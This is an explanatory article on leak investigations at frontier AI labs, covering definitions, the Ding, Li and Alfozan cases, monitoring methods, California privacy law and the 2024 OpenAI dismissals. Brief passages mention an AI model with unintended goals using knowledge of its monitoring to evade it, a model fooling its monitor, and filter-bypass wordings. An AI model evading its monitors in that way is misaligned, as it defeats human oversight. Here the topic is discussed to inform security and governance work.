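# Leak investigations at frontier AI labs: telling security threats from dissent

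## What counts as a leak, an insider threat, whistleblowing and dissent

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build the most capable AI models. Rivals and foreign intelligence services want their secrets, so the labs have to guard them even from their own staff. But staff are often the first to notice a danger, and warning anyone about it may mean revealing a secret.

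When confidential information gets out, a lab usually opens a leak investigation, in which its security, legal or personnel staff try to find out who disclosed it. These investigations became publicly controversial because some of the people labs later dismissed had earlier raised safety or security concerns, most prominently in OpenAI's dismissals of April 2024 and autumn 2026. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three researchers dismissed in autumn 2026, gave the employees' side in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. "Those of us who work on safety see risks before anyone else," they wrote. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is hard to dispute for models that a lab has not yet released, since very few outsiders have access to them.

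### Four words that people mix up

A leak is the disclosure of a company's confidential information to someone not authorised to have it, whatever the motive. If an engineer at a party tells a friend from another lab how her team rescued a failing training run, that is a leak, even if she is simply proud of the work and means no harm.

"Insider threat" is a wider term. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gives a definition meant for all kinds of organisations. An insider is anyone who has or once had authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them, and the threat is the potential for that person to use the access or knowledge to harm the organisation. The definition covers both deliberate and accidental harm, so it includes the employee who sells secrets and the one who mistypes an email address. An engineer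 who copies training code for a foreign intelligence service is a clear case, even if they get excellent performance reviews and never complain about anything.

*Organizational Dissidence*, a 1985 paper by the management scholars Near and Miceli, gives a standard scholarly definition of whistleblowing. It defines the term as the disclosure, by current or former members of an organisation, of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control to someone who may be able to act on it. The recipient can be inside or outside the organisation, though some scholars at the time counted only reports to outsiders. The whistleblower lacks the authority to stop the practice directly, but reporting it may be part of their job, as it is for an internal auditor.

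Suppose a lab employee who tests models for dangerous abilities finds that a new model gives usable help with growing a lethal virus. She then learns that her managers have told the regulator the test came back clean, so she sends the regulator her only proof, the confidential test result. This is clearly whistleblowing. Whether it is also a leak depends on whose permission counts, because the company gave none but a statute may have (the section "Which disclosures the law protects" covers this question).

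Dissent is open disagreement with a company's decisions, and it need not disclose anything confidential. A researcher who argues at a staff meeting that the launch date leaves too little time for testing discloses nothing new to colleagues. Near and Miceli would not call this whistleblowing. They treat a member's attempt to change something the organisation has a legitimate right to do as another form of dissidence. They also concede that legitimacy is in the eye of the beholder. This matters a lot at AI labs, because a researcher may think it reckless to test so little or release so fast when the chief executive sees only a scheduling decision.

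| Invented example | Leak? | Insider threat? | Whistleblowing? | Dissent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer at the party | Yes | Yes, through carelessness | No | No |
| Spy who never complains | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Tester who writes to the regulator | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Researcher at the staff meeting | No | No | Not on the company's view | Yes |

Most of the difficulty comes from the disputed cells. CISA lists "unauthorized disclosure of information" as an insider-threat behaviour alongside espionage, sabotage and terrorism, so a security officer who follows the definition literally could open the same kind of file on the tester as on the spy. The warning signs can also mislead. Those in a CISA (2024) fact sheet for personnel departments include conflicts with supervisors and visible stress over unmet expectations, and the researcher at the staff meeting might well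 show both while the spy shows neither. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has complained that US government agencies' policies against leaks sometimes fail to separate unauthorised leaks from disclosures that the law protects.

Employers have a real argument too, because a lab in which every employee decides alone which secrets to give out cannot promise anyone that it will keep them. Near and Miceli describe whistleblowing as a challenge to an organisation's authority structure, and they take seriously the worry that an employer who condones such challenges invites disorder. They weigh this worry against the value of what the whistleblower knows, which can help the organisation correct itself. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly holds that whistleblowers can surface misconduct and systemic risks, and that a clear reporting process should also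 limit the disclosure of trade secrets and of information that someone could use to compromise security. How much weight each side deserves depends on what the employee discloses and who receives it.

### What a lab has to protect

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model. The research organisation RAND (2024) explained why their loss would be so damaging. Training a frontier model takes huge amounts of computing power, data and expertise; reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief needs only the weights, hardware to run the model and its architecture (the structure that the numbers fit into), and can then use it without restrictions or monitoring. Criminals, competitors and foreign states could all do so, and the lab could not take the copy back. Defenders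 have one advantage, which is that frontier weights run to terabytes, so copying them is easier to notice. Weights are also rarely evidence of wrongdoing, since an employee who wants to show that a model is dangerous can show test results instead.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for building, training or running models. They are harder to contain because many fit in a few sentences. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reports that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A stolen method is not a working model, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the computers, data and engineers to apply it. The main beneficiaries are therefore competing labs and well-funded states.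 The harm may last only weeks, if others soon find or surpass the method, or it may last years. The study's 20 experts rated stealing methods through people, rather than by hacking, as highly feasible even for the least capable adversaries, so labs have a legitimate reason to worry about casual conversation. The study's main remedy is compartmentalisation, giving each employee only the knowledge that the job requires. This can also hinder whistleblowing, because fewer people can see enough to notice that something is wrong.

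A lab also knows the weaknesses in its own security, such as an unpatched hole in the network that holds the weights, a wording that gets a forbidden request past a filter, or a blind spot in the software that detects misuse. An attacker could use any of these until the lab fixes it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) adds that an AI model with goals its developers did not intend could use details of its own monitoring to evade it. The paper separates safeguards, which exist to catch violations, from the training practices that shape how a model behaves. Describing a particular safeguard may show an attacker what to target, but describing the training generally will not.

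Safety findings are what a lab has learned about how its models behave. They include tests of dangerous abilities, signs of deception, accounts of incidents and measures of monitorability (how far people can follow what a model is doing, for instance by reading its written reasoning). Regulators, independent researchers and other labs with similar models could use them. Disclosure mostly harms the company, through embarrassment or attention from regulators, and Charnock and colleagues want labs to disclose much of this material anyway. But a single document often mixes safety findings with details of security weaknesses. For example, a report might include both the finding that a model can fool its monitor and a transcript showing how it does so. An employee who forwards the whole report discloses the security weakness along with the safety finding.

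The remaining information concerns governance and business: who may use unreleased models, whether the lab followed its own safety policy, launch dates, finances, and board disputes. Investors and journalists want this information, and some of it has competitive value. Charnock and colleagues point out that a rival could benefit from learning about a new training run well before release, and that news of a lab moving computing power into its own AI research might push others to race. Other disclosures would only embarrass the lab. For example, they note that revealing a lab's lack of whistleblower protections would hurt its reputation but wouldn't help an attacker.

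### Who receives it

Near and Miceli's definition emphasizes whether the recipient can do something about the problem, while a security officer will care more about what the recipient could do with the secret. Both matter, and the usual recipients differ widely on both.

| Recipient | Ability to act on the problem | Ability to misuse the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Board member | High: can question or help to remove the chief executive | Low; already owes the company confidentiality |
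| Regulator | High where it has legal powers | Low, though thieves may target its files |
| The employee's lawyer | Indirect: advises on what the employee may disclose, and to whom | Low; professional duty of secrecy |
| Outside assessor (an independent organisation, such as METR, that a lab lets examine its models or incidents) | Moderate: can test the claim and press the lab | Low under a confidentiality agreement |
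| Outside researcher | Limited: can check the science | Varies; may have no agreement with the lab |
| Journalist | Indirect, through public pressure | Low personally, but publication reaches everyone |
| Competitor | Slight: can fix the same fault in its own models | High |
| Foreign state | Usually none over the lab | High |

The harm from a disclosure therefore depends on both the information and the recipient. For example, an engineer might know a way of filtering training data that cuts the cost of a training run by a fifth. If he describes it to a regulator, who trains no models, the lab loses almost nothing, and the main remaining risk is that someone steals it from the regulator. If he describes it to a competitor, the competitor can use it in every future training run. The harm from telling a small university group falls somewhere between the two, because the group cannot afford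 to use the method at full scale but might pass it to someone who can. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues raise the same possibility about thieves who lack the resources to exploit what they take.

Leaks to the same recipient can do different harm, depending on what they reveal. One employee might tell a journalist that the lab skipped a safety test it had publicly promised to run. Publishing this damages the company and informs the public, but doesn't help an attacker. Another employee might give the same journalist the exact wording that switches off the filter against questions about weapons. If the journalist prints it, any reader can use it until the lab repairs the filter. The second employee's warning may be more urgent, but the employee could have reported that the filter fails without revealing the wording.

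Several proposals build on this distinction. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving the public high-level summaries and giving regulators or trusted assessors the sensitive detail, through secure channels or under confidentiality agreements. They have some evidence that this works. A METR staff member spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems by attacking them, and found several new vulnerabilities. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) makes a similar distinction for whistleblowers. They could describe a suspected violation of an agreement in general terms and point investigators towards it, but could not hand over models, data or code digitally outside a system built to keep that material confidential.

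An employee can still misjudge what is safe to share with whom. He may not know that a researcher he trusts also advises a competitor, or that a harmless-looking detail fills a gap in what a rival already knows. That is a fair reason for a lab to want such decisions to go through it, though a weaker one when the employee wants to report the lab's own conduct.

### Who does what inside a lab

The security team looks for signs of theft or leaking and gathers the technical evidence. OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* describes someone who writes the rules that flag suspicious activity and supplies evidence to the personnel and legal departments and other investigators. Another OpenAI advertisement, for a *Secure Manufacturing & Stealth Investigator*, covers unreleased products and hardware, and puts "unauthorized disclosure, suspected leaks,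 insider risk" in the same job as theft, tampering and surveillance by adversaries. At least in that part of the company, the same person may look for both spies and the source of a news story.

The personnel department keeps performance and disciplinary records and usually handles dismissals. It often receives employees' complaints too, so it can hold records of both what someone reported and what that person allegedly did. The legal department, whose client is the company, writes the confidentiality agreements, advises on whether the law protects a disclosure, and defends the company if a dismissed employee sues.

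CISA recommends that these departments work as one team. According to a summary of the agency's January 2026 guidance on Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, the team may include threat analysts, personnel staff, lawyers, information and physical security staff and operations managers. The list does not include anyone whose job is to protect whistleblowers. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) requires federal agencies that handle classified information to develop their insider threat programmes with lawyers and civil liberties officials, in line with whistleblower protections. It also recommends that whistleblower protection officials join the group that sets up the programme.

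The chief executive oversees the departments and can normally approve or stop the dismissal of a prominent employee, who may have criticised the chief executive's own decisions. The board of directors appoints the chief executive and can remove them. Boards differ from lab to lab. At Anthropic, stockholders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect the directors. The Trust's members have no financial stake in the company, and its appointees became a majority of the board when Vas Narasimhan joined.

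OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee governs safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, according to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Fortune (2025) reported that regulators in California and Delaware made oversight by the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, a key part of the agreements that let OpenAI adopt a new business structure. The committee can require changes and even halt a model's release, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), which also cites Kolter's court testimony that it has delayed releases. These are powers over models, and a say in firing employees would be a separate power. Korbak and colleagues nevertheless addressed their letter to this committee, along with OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, saying that all three bodies oversee safety and that the way the company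 handled their own firing bears directly on it.

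## How labs look for insiders who leak or steal

Labs investigate their own staff because some insiders at AI companies take secrets. A jury has convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI trade secrets, xAI has sued a former engineer over files it says he copied, and federal prosecutors have charged an OpenAI engineer with bugging a meeting room. The Google case is the best documented because it went to trial.

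### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres, so he had permission to read confidential documents about them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account over about a year, starting in May 2022. The files described Google's own AI chips, the systems it builds around the chips it buys, and the software that lets thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. They could save a company a lot of time and money in building the machinery to train a model, though they did not include a trained model.

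In June 2022, the chief executive of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, offered Ding a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023, Ding had founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, which proposed to build software for managing AI supercomputers. He did not tell Google about the offer or his company. That November, he sent Zhisuan's chat group a document that mentioned the team's experience with Google's computing platform and said they only had to "replicate and upgrade it".

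Google was slow to discover the extent of Ding's uploads. On 2 December 2023 Ding, who was in China, uploaded more files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. An investigator questioned him six days later. Ding said he wanted the files as evidence of his work and had no intention of leaving, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier files or the two companies. He resigned on 26 December. A few days later Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It then cut off his access, locked his laptop remotely and searched his network history, where it finally found the year of uploads. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

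So Google had recorded the evidence up to 19 months before anyone there looked at it properly. Companies can record what employees do much more easily than they can pick out the activity that matters.

In January 2026 the jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts, seven of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California said the trial evidence showed that Ding took more than 2,000 pages, told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, and downloaded the files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. According to The Wire China, prosecutors alleged a larger theft of 105 trade secrets and more than 1,200 uploaded documents, which ran to over 14,000 pages.

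In August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's seven espionage convictions but upheld his theft convictions. Economic espionage, unlike theft of trade secrets, requires a link to a foreign state, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

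Prosecutors relied on things Ding did in late 2023 to show what he had intended months earlier, when he copied the files. Courthouse News quoted Judge Chhabria as saying it was "very hard for me to conclude that he had that intent in April" from what Ding did in September or October. The prosecutors had search warrants, Ding's emails and his pitches to investors, and they still could not prove for whose benefit he acted. A company's security team usually has much less evidence when it decides why an employee shared something.

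On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay Google nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing. In October the US State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

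### The xAI and OpenAI cases

xAI's case against Xuechen Li is a civil suit, which the company filed in a federal court in California in August 2025. According to xAI's complaint, Li was an early engineer on Grok, the company's chatbot. He sold about $7 million of company stock, accepted a job at OpenAI, and copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal system shortly before he resigned that July. xAI alleges that it discovered the copying afterwards and that Li admitted to taking files in a meeting where his lawyer was present. In September 2025 Judge Rita Lin issued a temporary order that restricted Li's work on generative AI for OpenAI and made him hand over devices and accounts for examination. Judges grant such orders to prevent harm while a case goes on. The order did not establish that Li had stolen anything.

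The OpenAI case is a criminal case, and much of it is still unclear. On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in a conference room at its San Francisco offices. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at the company, and OpenAI dismissed him.

The evidence investigators have made public is mostly about where Alfozan went and what he looked up. According to the criminal complaint, as described in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the room had no camera when someone installed the device, but cameras elsewhere showed him near the room about six times in September, although he wasn't authorized to use it. He had also repeatedly made queries about the company's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars. OpenAI then put a camera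 in the room, and the FBI says it filmed him coming in and checking behind the television. Shortly before his arrest, he left a bag unattended in another room with his wallet, identification and a second recording device inside. OpenAI says it used its own AI models to work out what the device was and where it came from, which helped it identify the employee who planted it. The company has found no sign that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data.

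Prosecutors have charged Alfozan only with intercepting or trying to intercept oral communications. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November and faces up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Wall Street Journal. The complaint does not explain why he wanted the recordings.

Prosecutors have hinted at a connection with the Saudi state but have not charged one. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026), which covered Judge Alex Tse's first refusal of bail, reported that they told the court Alfozan was in frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family. They also said he had booked one-way flights to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. According to prosecutors, the Saudi government originally paid for his wife's and baby's tickets, and a member of the Saudi military rebooked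 them after a cancellation. The defence answered that the military man was a brother-in-law of Alfozan's wife, and that she left because of a visa problem and planned to return.

By late November the espionage theory looked weaker, at least for the moment. The defence wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered foreign agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume the investigation was complete. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) summarises both filings from a CNBC report. On 24 November Tse agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond. He was to pay half, and three long-term friends were to guarantee the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). His trial is due to start in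 January 2027, according to a later 凤凰网 report.

Ding was convicted of theft. Li is accused of taking files, and Alfozan of planting a microphone. None of these cases depends on what the man thought of his employer or whether he had criticised it. By contrast, in the investigations described later, the question is often whether an employee's conversation with an outsider went too far.

### How investigators work

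An insider risk team at OpenAI was partly responsible for protecting model weights and other secrets from insiders. In 2025 OpenAI dismissed some of the team's members, as Zafar reported in *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*, which summarises an article in The Information. OpenAI confirmed the dismissals and said it had to adapt to a wider range of threats as it grew. Without knowing how many people left or who replaced them, an outsider can't tell whether the dismissals strengthened or weakened OpenAI's defences.

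Security teams use the same records for routine monitoring and for leak investigations. In routine monitoring, they watch for unusual behaviour across the whole company without any particular leak in mind. In a leak investigation, they already know that something got out, often because they have read it in the news, and they work backwards to find the source.

**Access logs** are the basic evidence. The U.S. Department of Justice has described Google's in unusual detail, because prosecutors in a trade-secrets case have to show that the owner took reasonable steps to protect the secrets. Google recorded file transfers out of its network, when and where employees used their door badges, and the IP addresses they logged in from. Software and human analysts checked this data for suspicious activity. For instance, if someone badged into an office in California while their account logged in from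 another country, the system raised an "Impossible Location Signal" and alerted the security team.

Logs like these are good evidence that a file moved, but weaker evidence of whether it should have. Ding's job entitled him to read the documents he stole, and many honest employees save work in the wrong place because it is convenient. To tell a thief from an honest employee, an investigator needs to know something about the person's job, what they did with the file afterwards, and whether they had a reason for moving it.

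**Restricted project groups** make the logs more useful by giving investigators a shorter list of suspects when something leaks. Google had restricted access to the secrets Ding took, allowing only employees whose duties related to them. If a lab gives 40 people access to the design of an unreleased model and the design appears in a newspaper, the security team has 40 people to consider instead of perhaps several thousand. But the leaker may be someone outside the group who heard about the design from one of the 40 over lunch, and the logs would not record that conversation.

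**Comparing documents with what was published** can shorten the list further. Suppose the newspaper gives a launch date that appeared only in the second draft of a memo, and 12 people opened that draft. Investigators will start with those 12. A company can also circulate slightly different versions of a document, so that a published quotation points to one copy. An exact match can be very strong evidence. A general story is weaker evidence, because a reporter may have assembled it from several people who each knew part of it, or from someone who never saw any document.

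OpenAI has reportedly automated part of this comparison. When an article about its internal affairs appears, security staff give the text to a special version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents and employees' emails and Slack messages. It identifies files or channels that contain the published information and who had access to them, then suggests possible sources. This account comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, which summarizes a report in The Information that cited one person familiar with the matter. Nobody has publicly shown that the tool has caught a leaker. OpenAI engineers have separately described an internal AI agent that answers questions from company data, including Slack messages and Google Docs, and The Decoder suggests that the leak-finding version may be built on something similar.

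If the report is right, the main change is in speed. A human investigator might take weeks to read the messages of a few hundred people, so a company would do it only for a serious leak. A model can read them in minutes, so the company could do it for every unwelcome article. The model can also search by meaning, so it could find a Slack thread that discusses the article's subject in different words.

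That last ability can cast suspicion on dissenters. Suppose an article reports that a lab shortened its safety testing before a launch. The messages most similar to it will probably come from employees who complained about the change at the time, and who may have had nothing to do with the article. An investigator who understands this can treat the tool's output as a list of places to look and check whether any of those people contacted the reporter, but one under pressure to name someone may be less careful. The tool also offers no obvious way to tell whether the law protects the source's disclosure.

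**Interviews** usually come next, but sometimes they come first. They can produce an admission, as xAI says happened with Li, or an innocent explanation that wasn't clear from the logs. But Ding gave a false explanation and a signed statement in his first interview, and he was still employed almost three weeks later. An honest but frightened employee may also misremember a conversation from two months ago, then look like a liar when a message contradicts the account.

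**Device inspection** is the most intrusive of the usual methods, because a phone or laptop can hold deleted files, records of connected drives and conversations that never passed through company systems. A company can inspect its own equipment fairly easily. Google could lock Ding's work laptop remotely and collect it, along with his work phone, because it owned them. To search his personal devices, the FBI went to a judge for a warrant.

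### What a lab may demand from a personal phone

Personal phones matter in leak investigations because people often use them to talk to outsiders. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's security team asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones and then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. The section "OpenAI's dismissals of autumn 2026" gives both sides' accounts.

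Most of the big American labs have their main offices in California, where section 980 of the Labor Code restricts what employers can ask about "personal social media". The law defines that term broadly, to include text and instant messages, email, photographs, videos and online accounts. On a plain reading, the definition covers a private Signal conversation.

The general rule is strict. An employer may not require or even request that an employee

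- disclose a username or password so that the employer can get into personal social media,
- open personal social media in the employer's presence, or
- divulge any personal social media.

The section makes an exception for investigations, preserving an employer's existing right to request personal social media that it reasonably believes to be relevant to an investigation of alleged employee misconduct or lawbreaking. The employer may use what it receives only for that investigation or a related proceeding. A leak investigation will often qualify, since disclosing confidential information against company rules is alleged misconduct. So a lab that has some reason to think an employee sent a secret design to a particular outsider can probably ask to see the messages between them about it. A request for every message on the employee's phone would be harder to justify, because the lab would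 have to reasonably believe that conversations with a doctor or a spouse are relevant too.

The exception preserves a right to "request" material but does not mention a right to require it. Of the three prohibitions above, only the one on divulging material expressly refers to the exception. An employee could therefore argue that the lab may ask for copies of relevant messages but may never ask anyone to open Signal in front of a security officer. The lab would answer that the exception begins "Nothing in this section shall affect", which seems to cover all three prohibitions. Both readings are plausible, and there is little appellate case law on the question.

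An employee can refuse, and the lab has no police powers, so it cannot lawfully take the phone by force or break into it. Section 980 forbids an employer to dismiss or otherwise punish an employee for refusing a request that breaks the section, but it does not protect someone who refuses a lawful request. Most Californian employees work "at will", so the employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not prohibit. An employee's consent is therefore not very free, because they usually have to guess during the meeting, without a lawyer, how a court would later read an ambiguous statute.

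California's constitution adds a right to privacy, which the state's supreme court applied to private organisations as well as the government in *Hill v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (1994). Courts consider whether the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy and how serious the intrusion was, and weigh the intrusion against the organisation's reasons for it. This test generally favours employees on their own phones and employers on company equipment. In *TBG Insurance Services v. Superior Court* (2002), for example, a Californian appeal court ruled against an employee who objected to handing over a computer his employer had supplied for home use, because he had signed a policy that let the employer monitor it. Section 980 likewise lets an employer demand the password to a device it issued.

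Many people use one phone for both work and private life, which complicates leak investigations. If an employee has installed company email or device management software on a personal phone, the terms they accepted may give the company rights over the work data on it. Those terms do not automatically extend to private conversations on the same phone.

### Why dissenters attract suspicion

These methods can flag dissenters much more often than other employees, though none is designed to, partly because of the jobs that many dissenters do. A researcher who tests models for dangerous behaviour needs to see work from several teams, so they will be on the access lists for many sensitive documents and will be a suspect when one of them leaks. The same researcher may speak often to outside assessors, academics and safety staff at other labs, sometimes because the lab has asked them to. A security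 analyst who looks only at the pattern of contacts will see someone who has many outside contacts and access to many secrets.

The *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats*, a standard handbook from the CERT Division at Carnegie Mellon University, treats disgruntlement itself as a warning sign, as does the US National Insider Threat Task Force. CERT's researchers studied real cases and found that employees who sabotaged their employers' systems had often become angry after a setback at work, such as a demotion or a pay dispute. A manager who notices this anger early may be able to resolve the grievance before the employee does any damage.

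But the link with discontent is clearest for sabotage. CERT found a different pattern in intellectual property theft, where people commonly took material they had worked on themselves, within a few weeks of leaving for another job or to start their own business. Ding roughly fits this pattern, and so does Li if xAI's allegations are true. A lab worried about theft would therefore do better to watch for large file transfers by people about to leave than for angry posts on Slack.

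When someone leaks to the press, a lab has some reason to suspect dissenters. An employee who has argued for months that a model is unsafe, and lost, has a motive to tell a journalist that a contented colleague lacks. But most people who lose an argument at work don't go to a journalist, and the few who do are often hard to distinguish from the rest. Even if dissent is associated with leaking, a lab that suspects people because they dissented can be wrong about nearly all of them.

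### Counting the false alarms

A hypothetical lab has 5,000 staff. Five are harmful leakers who pass secrets to competitors or foreign states, and another 200 are dissenters who criticise the lab openly and leak nothing. The lab's monitoring system flags 90% of the leakers, which would be a very good detection rate. It also wrongly flags 10% of the dissenters, because of their access, contacts and complaints, and 1% of everyone else.

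| Group | Staff | Chance of a flag | People flagged | Share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful leakers | 5 | 90% | 4.5 | 6% |
| Dissenters who leak nothing | 200 | 10% | 20 | 28% |
| Everyone else | 4,795 | 1% | 48 | 66% |
| Total | 5,000 | | about 72 | 100% |

The system flags about 72 people, and only four or five of them (about 6%) are leakers. Dissenters make up 4% of the staff but 28% of those flagged.

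Few of the people flagged are leakers, even though the system catches 90% of leakers and wrongly flags only 1% of ordinary staff, because leakers are so rare. One per cent of 4,795 people is about ten times as many as 90% of five. If there were 50 leakers instead of five, with the same error rates, 40% of the people flagged would be leakers. Nobody outside the labs knows the true rates, and the labs may not know them either, because uncaught leakers never enter the statistics. The exact percentages therefore matter less than the general result, which holds whenever leakers are rare and the system makes more mistakes about dissenters than about others.

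A flag raises the chance that a given employee is a leaker from 0.1% to about 6%, so a lab that ignored flags would miss real thieves. That is enough to justify an inquiry but far from enough to justify a dismissal, since a lab that fired everyone flagged would fire about 15 innocent people for each leaker. The lab can check whether a flagged employee has moved any unusual files with almost no harm to an innocent person, but a flag seems a poor basis for more intrusive methods such as reading private messages, which would harm that person a lot.

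Security professionals reasonably reply that competent investigators look for several signs that point to the same person and never rely on one flag. In OpenAI's investigation of the meeting-room device, for example, camera footage showed Alfozan near the room, his queries showed an interest in meeting rooms, and the new camera then reportedly filmed him going to the device.

The arithmetic partly supports them. Suppose the lab applies a second test to the 72 flagged people, with the same error rates as the first but unrelated mistakes. About four leakers would remain on the list, along with two dissenters and, on average, half an ordinary employee. The chance that a person on the list is a leaker would rise from 6% to 62%, but four in five of the innocent people still on it would now be dissenters.

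But the second test's mistakes may well be related to the first's. If the first test flagged a researcher for talking to outside assessors, and the second looks for an unusual number of encrypted messages to people outside the company, both may be measuring the same innocent activity. Suppose the second test wrongly flags half of the 20 dissenters the first test flagged, and performs as before on everybody else. The list of people flagged by both tests would then contain about four leakers (28%) and ten dissenters (69%).

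So the number of signs matters less than whether they are independent and whether an innocent dissenter would be likely to show them. Wide access, outside contacts and open criticism often come together in the same job, so they should count as roughly one sign. A copy of the secret design in a personal account is stronger evidence, because being a critic doesn't make someone more likely to have one. An investigator who has only the first kind of sign should keep looking for the second or close the case. Whether investigators do this depends partly on who supervises them (see "Who should run a leak investigation and who should check it").

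## OpenAI's dismissals of April 2024

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner has since told his side at length, and OpenAI has replied in a few sentences. Almost nothing is public about the evidence against Izmailov.

Aschenbrenner was an unusual dissenter because he wanted OpenAI to guard its secrets more tightly. In 2023 he joined the company's new superalignment team, which was meant to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with the researcher Jan Leike.

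Most of the public detail about the dismissal comes from an interview that Aschenbrenner gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024. He had a stake in how his account came across. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy…* (Goldman, 2025) reports that he was launching a hedge fund and a long essay on the future of AI at about the same time. But he also told Patel that he had turned down close to $1 million of OpenAI equity rather than sign an exit agreement (see "Contracts and company rules that restrict what employees can say"). That suggests he wanted to be free to speak, though it doesn't show that his account is accurate or complete.

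### The 2023 intrusion and the fight over Sam Altman

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its AI technologies from an employee forum, but did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its AI. This account comes from two unnamed people who spoke to The New York Times, whose report also ran in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Executives told staff at a company-wide meeting in April 2023. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private person with no links to a foreign state. Some employees worried that China could do the same.

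That November the board removed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever, then a director, had helped remove him. In an October 2025 deposition (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*), he confirmed that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo. It accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Fortune's (2026) report on Sutskever's later court testimony. This memo is separate from Aschenbrenner's, which was about security. After the removal, Sutskever changed his mind and signed a letter calling for Altman's return, hoping to save the company.

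Aschenbrenner was one of the few employees who did not sign the letter. He told Patel that he thought the directors should probably resign because they had lost the staff's trust, but that the letter should have called for an independent board. The Information later described him as an ally of Sutskever, and Aschenbrenner has said that Sutskever praised him warmly when he came up for promotion. Nobody has published evidence that Aschenbrenner helped to remove Altman.

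### The security memo

In 2023 Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo about OpenAI's security, which he considered "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He says he first gave it to a few colleagues and a couple of senior leaders, who mostly found it helpful. A few weeks later, after a "major security incident", he sent it to a couple of board members.

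He says he learned within days that the company's leaders were very unhappy, apparently because the board had pressed them about security. HR gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board. He says an HR employee told him that worrying about spying by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive. He concedes he probably wasn't at his most diplomatic.

Aschenbrenner is the only source for the warning and for everything the personnel department allegedly told him. OpenAI agrees that he raised security concerns, including with the board, but its public statements do not mention a warning. Neither side has published the memo, and Aschenbrenner did not tell Patel which directors received it or in which month. Most of the board changed after the November crisis, so an outsider can't tell whether he sent it to the directors who removed Altman.

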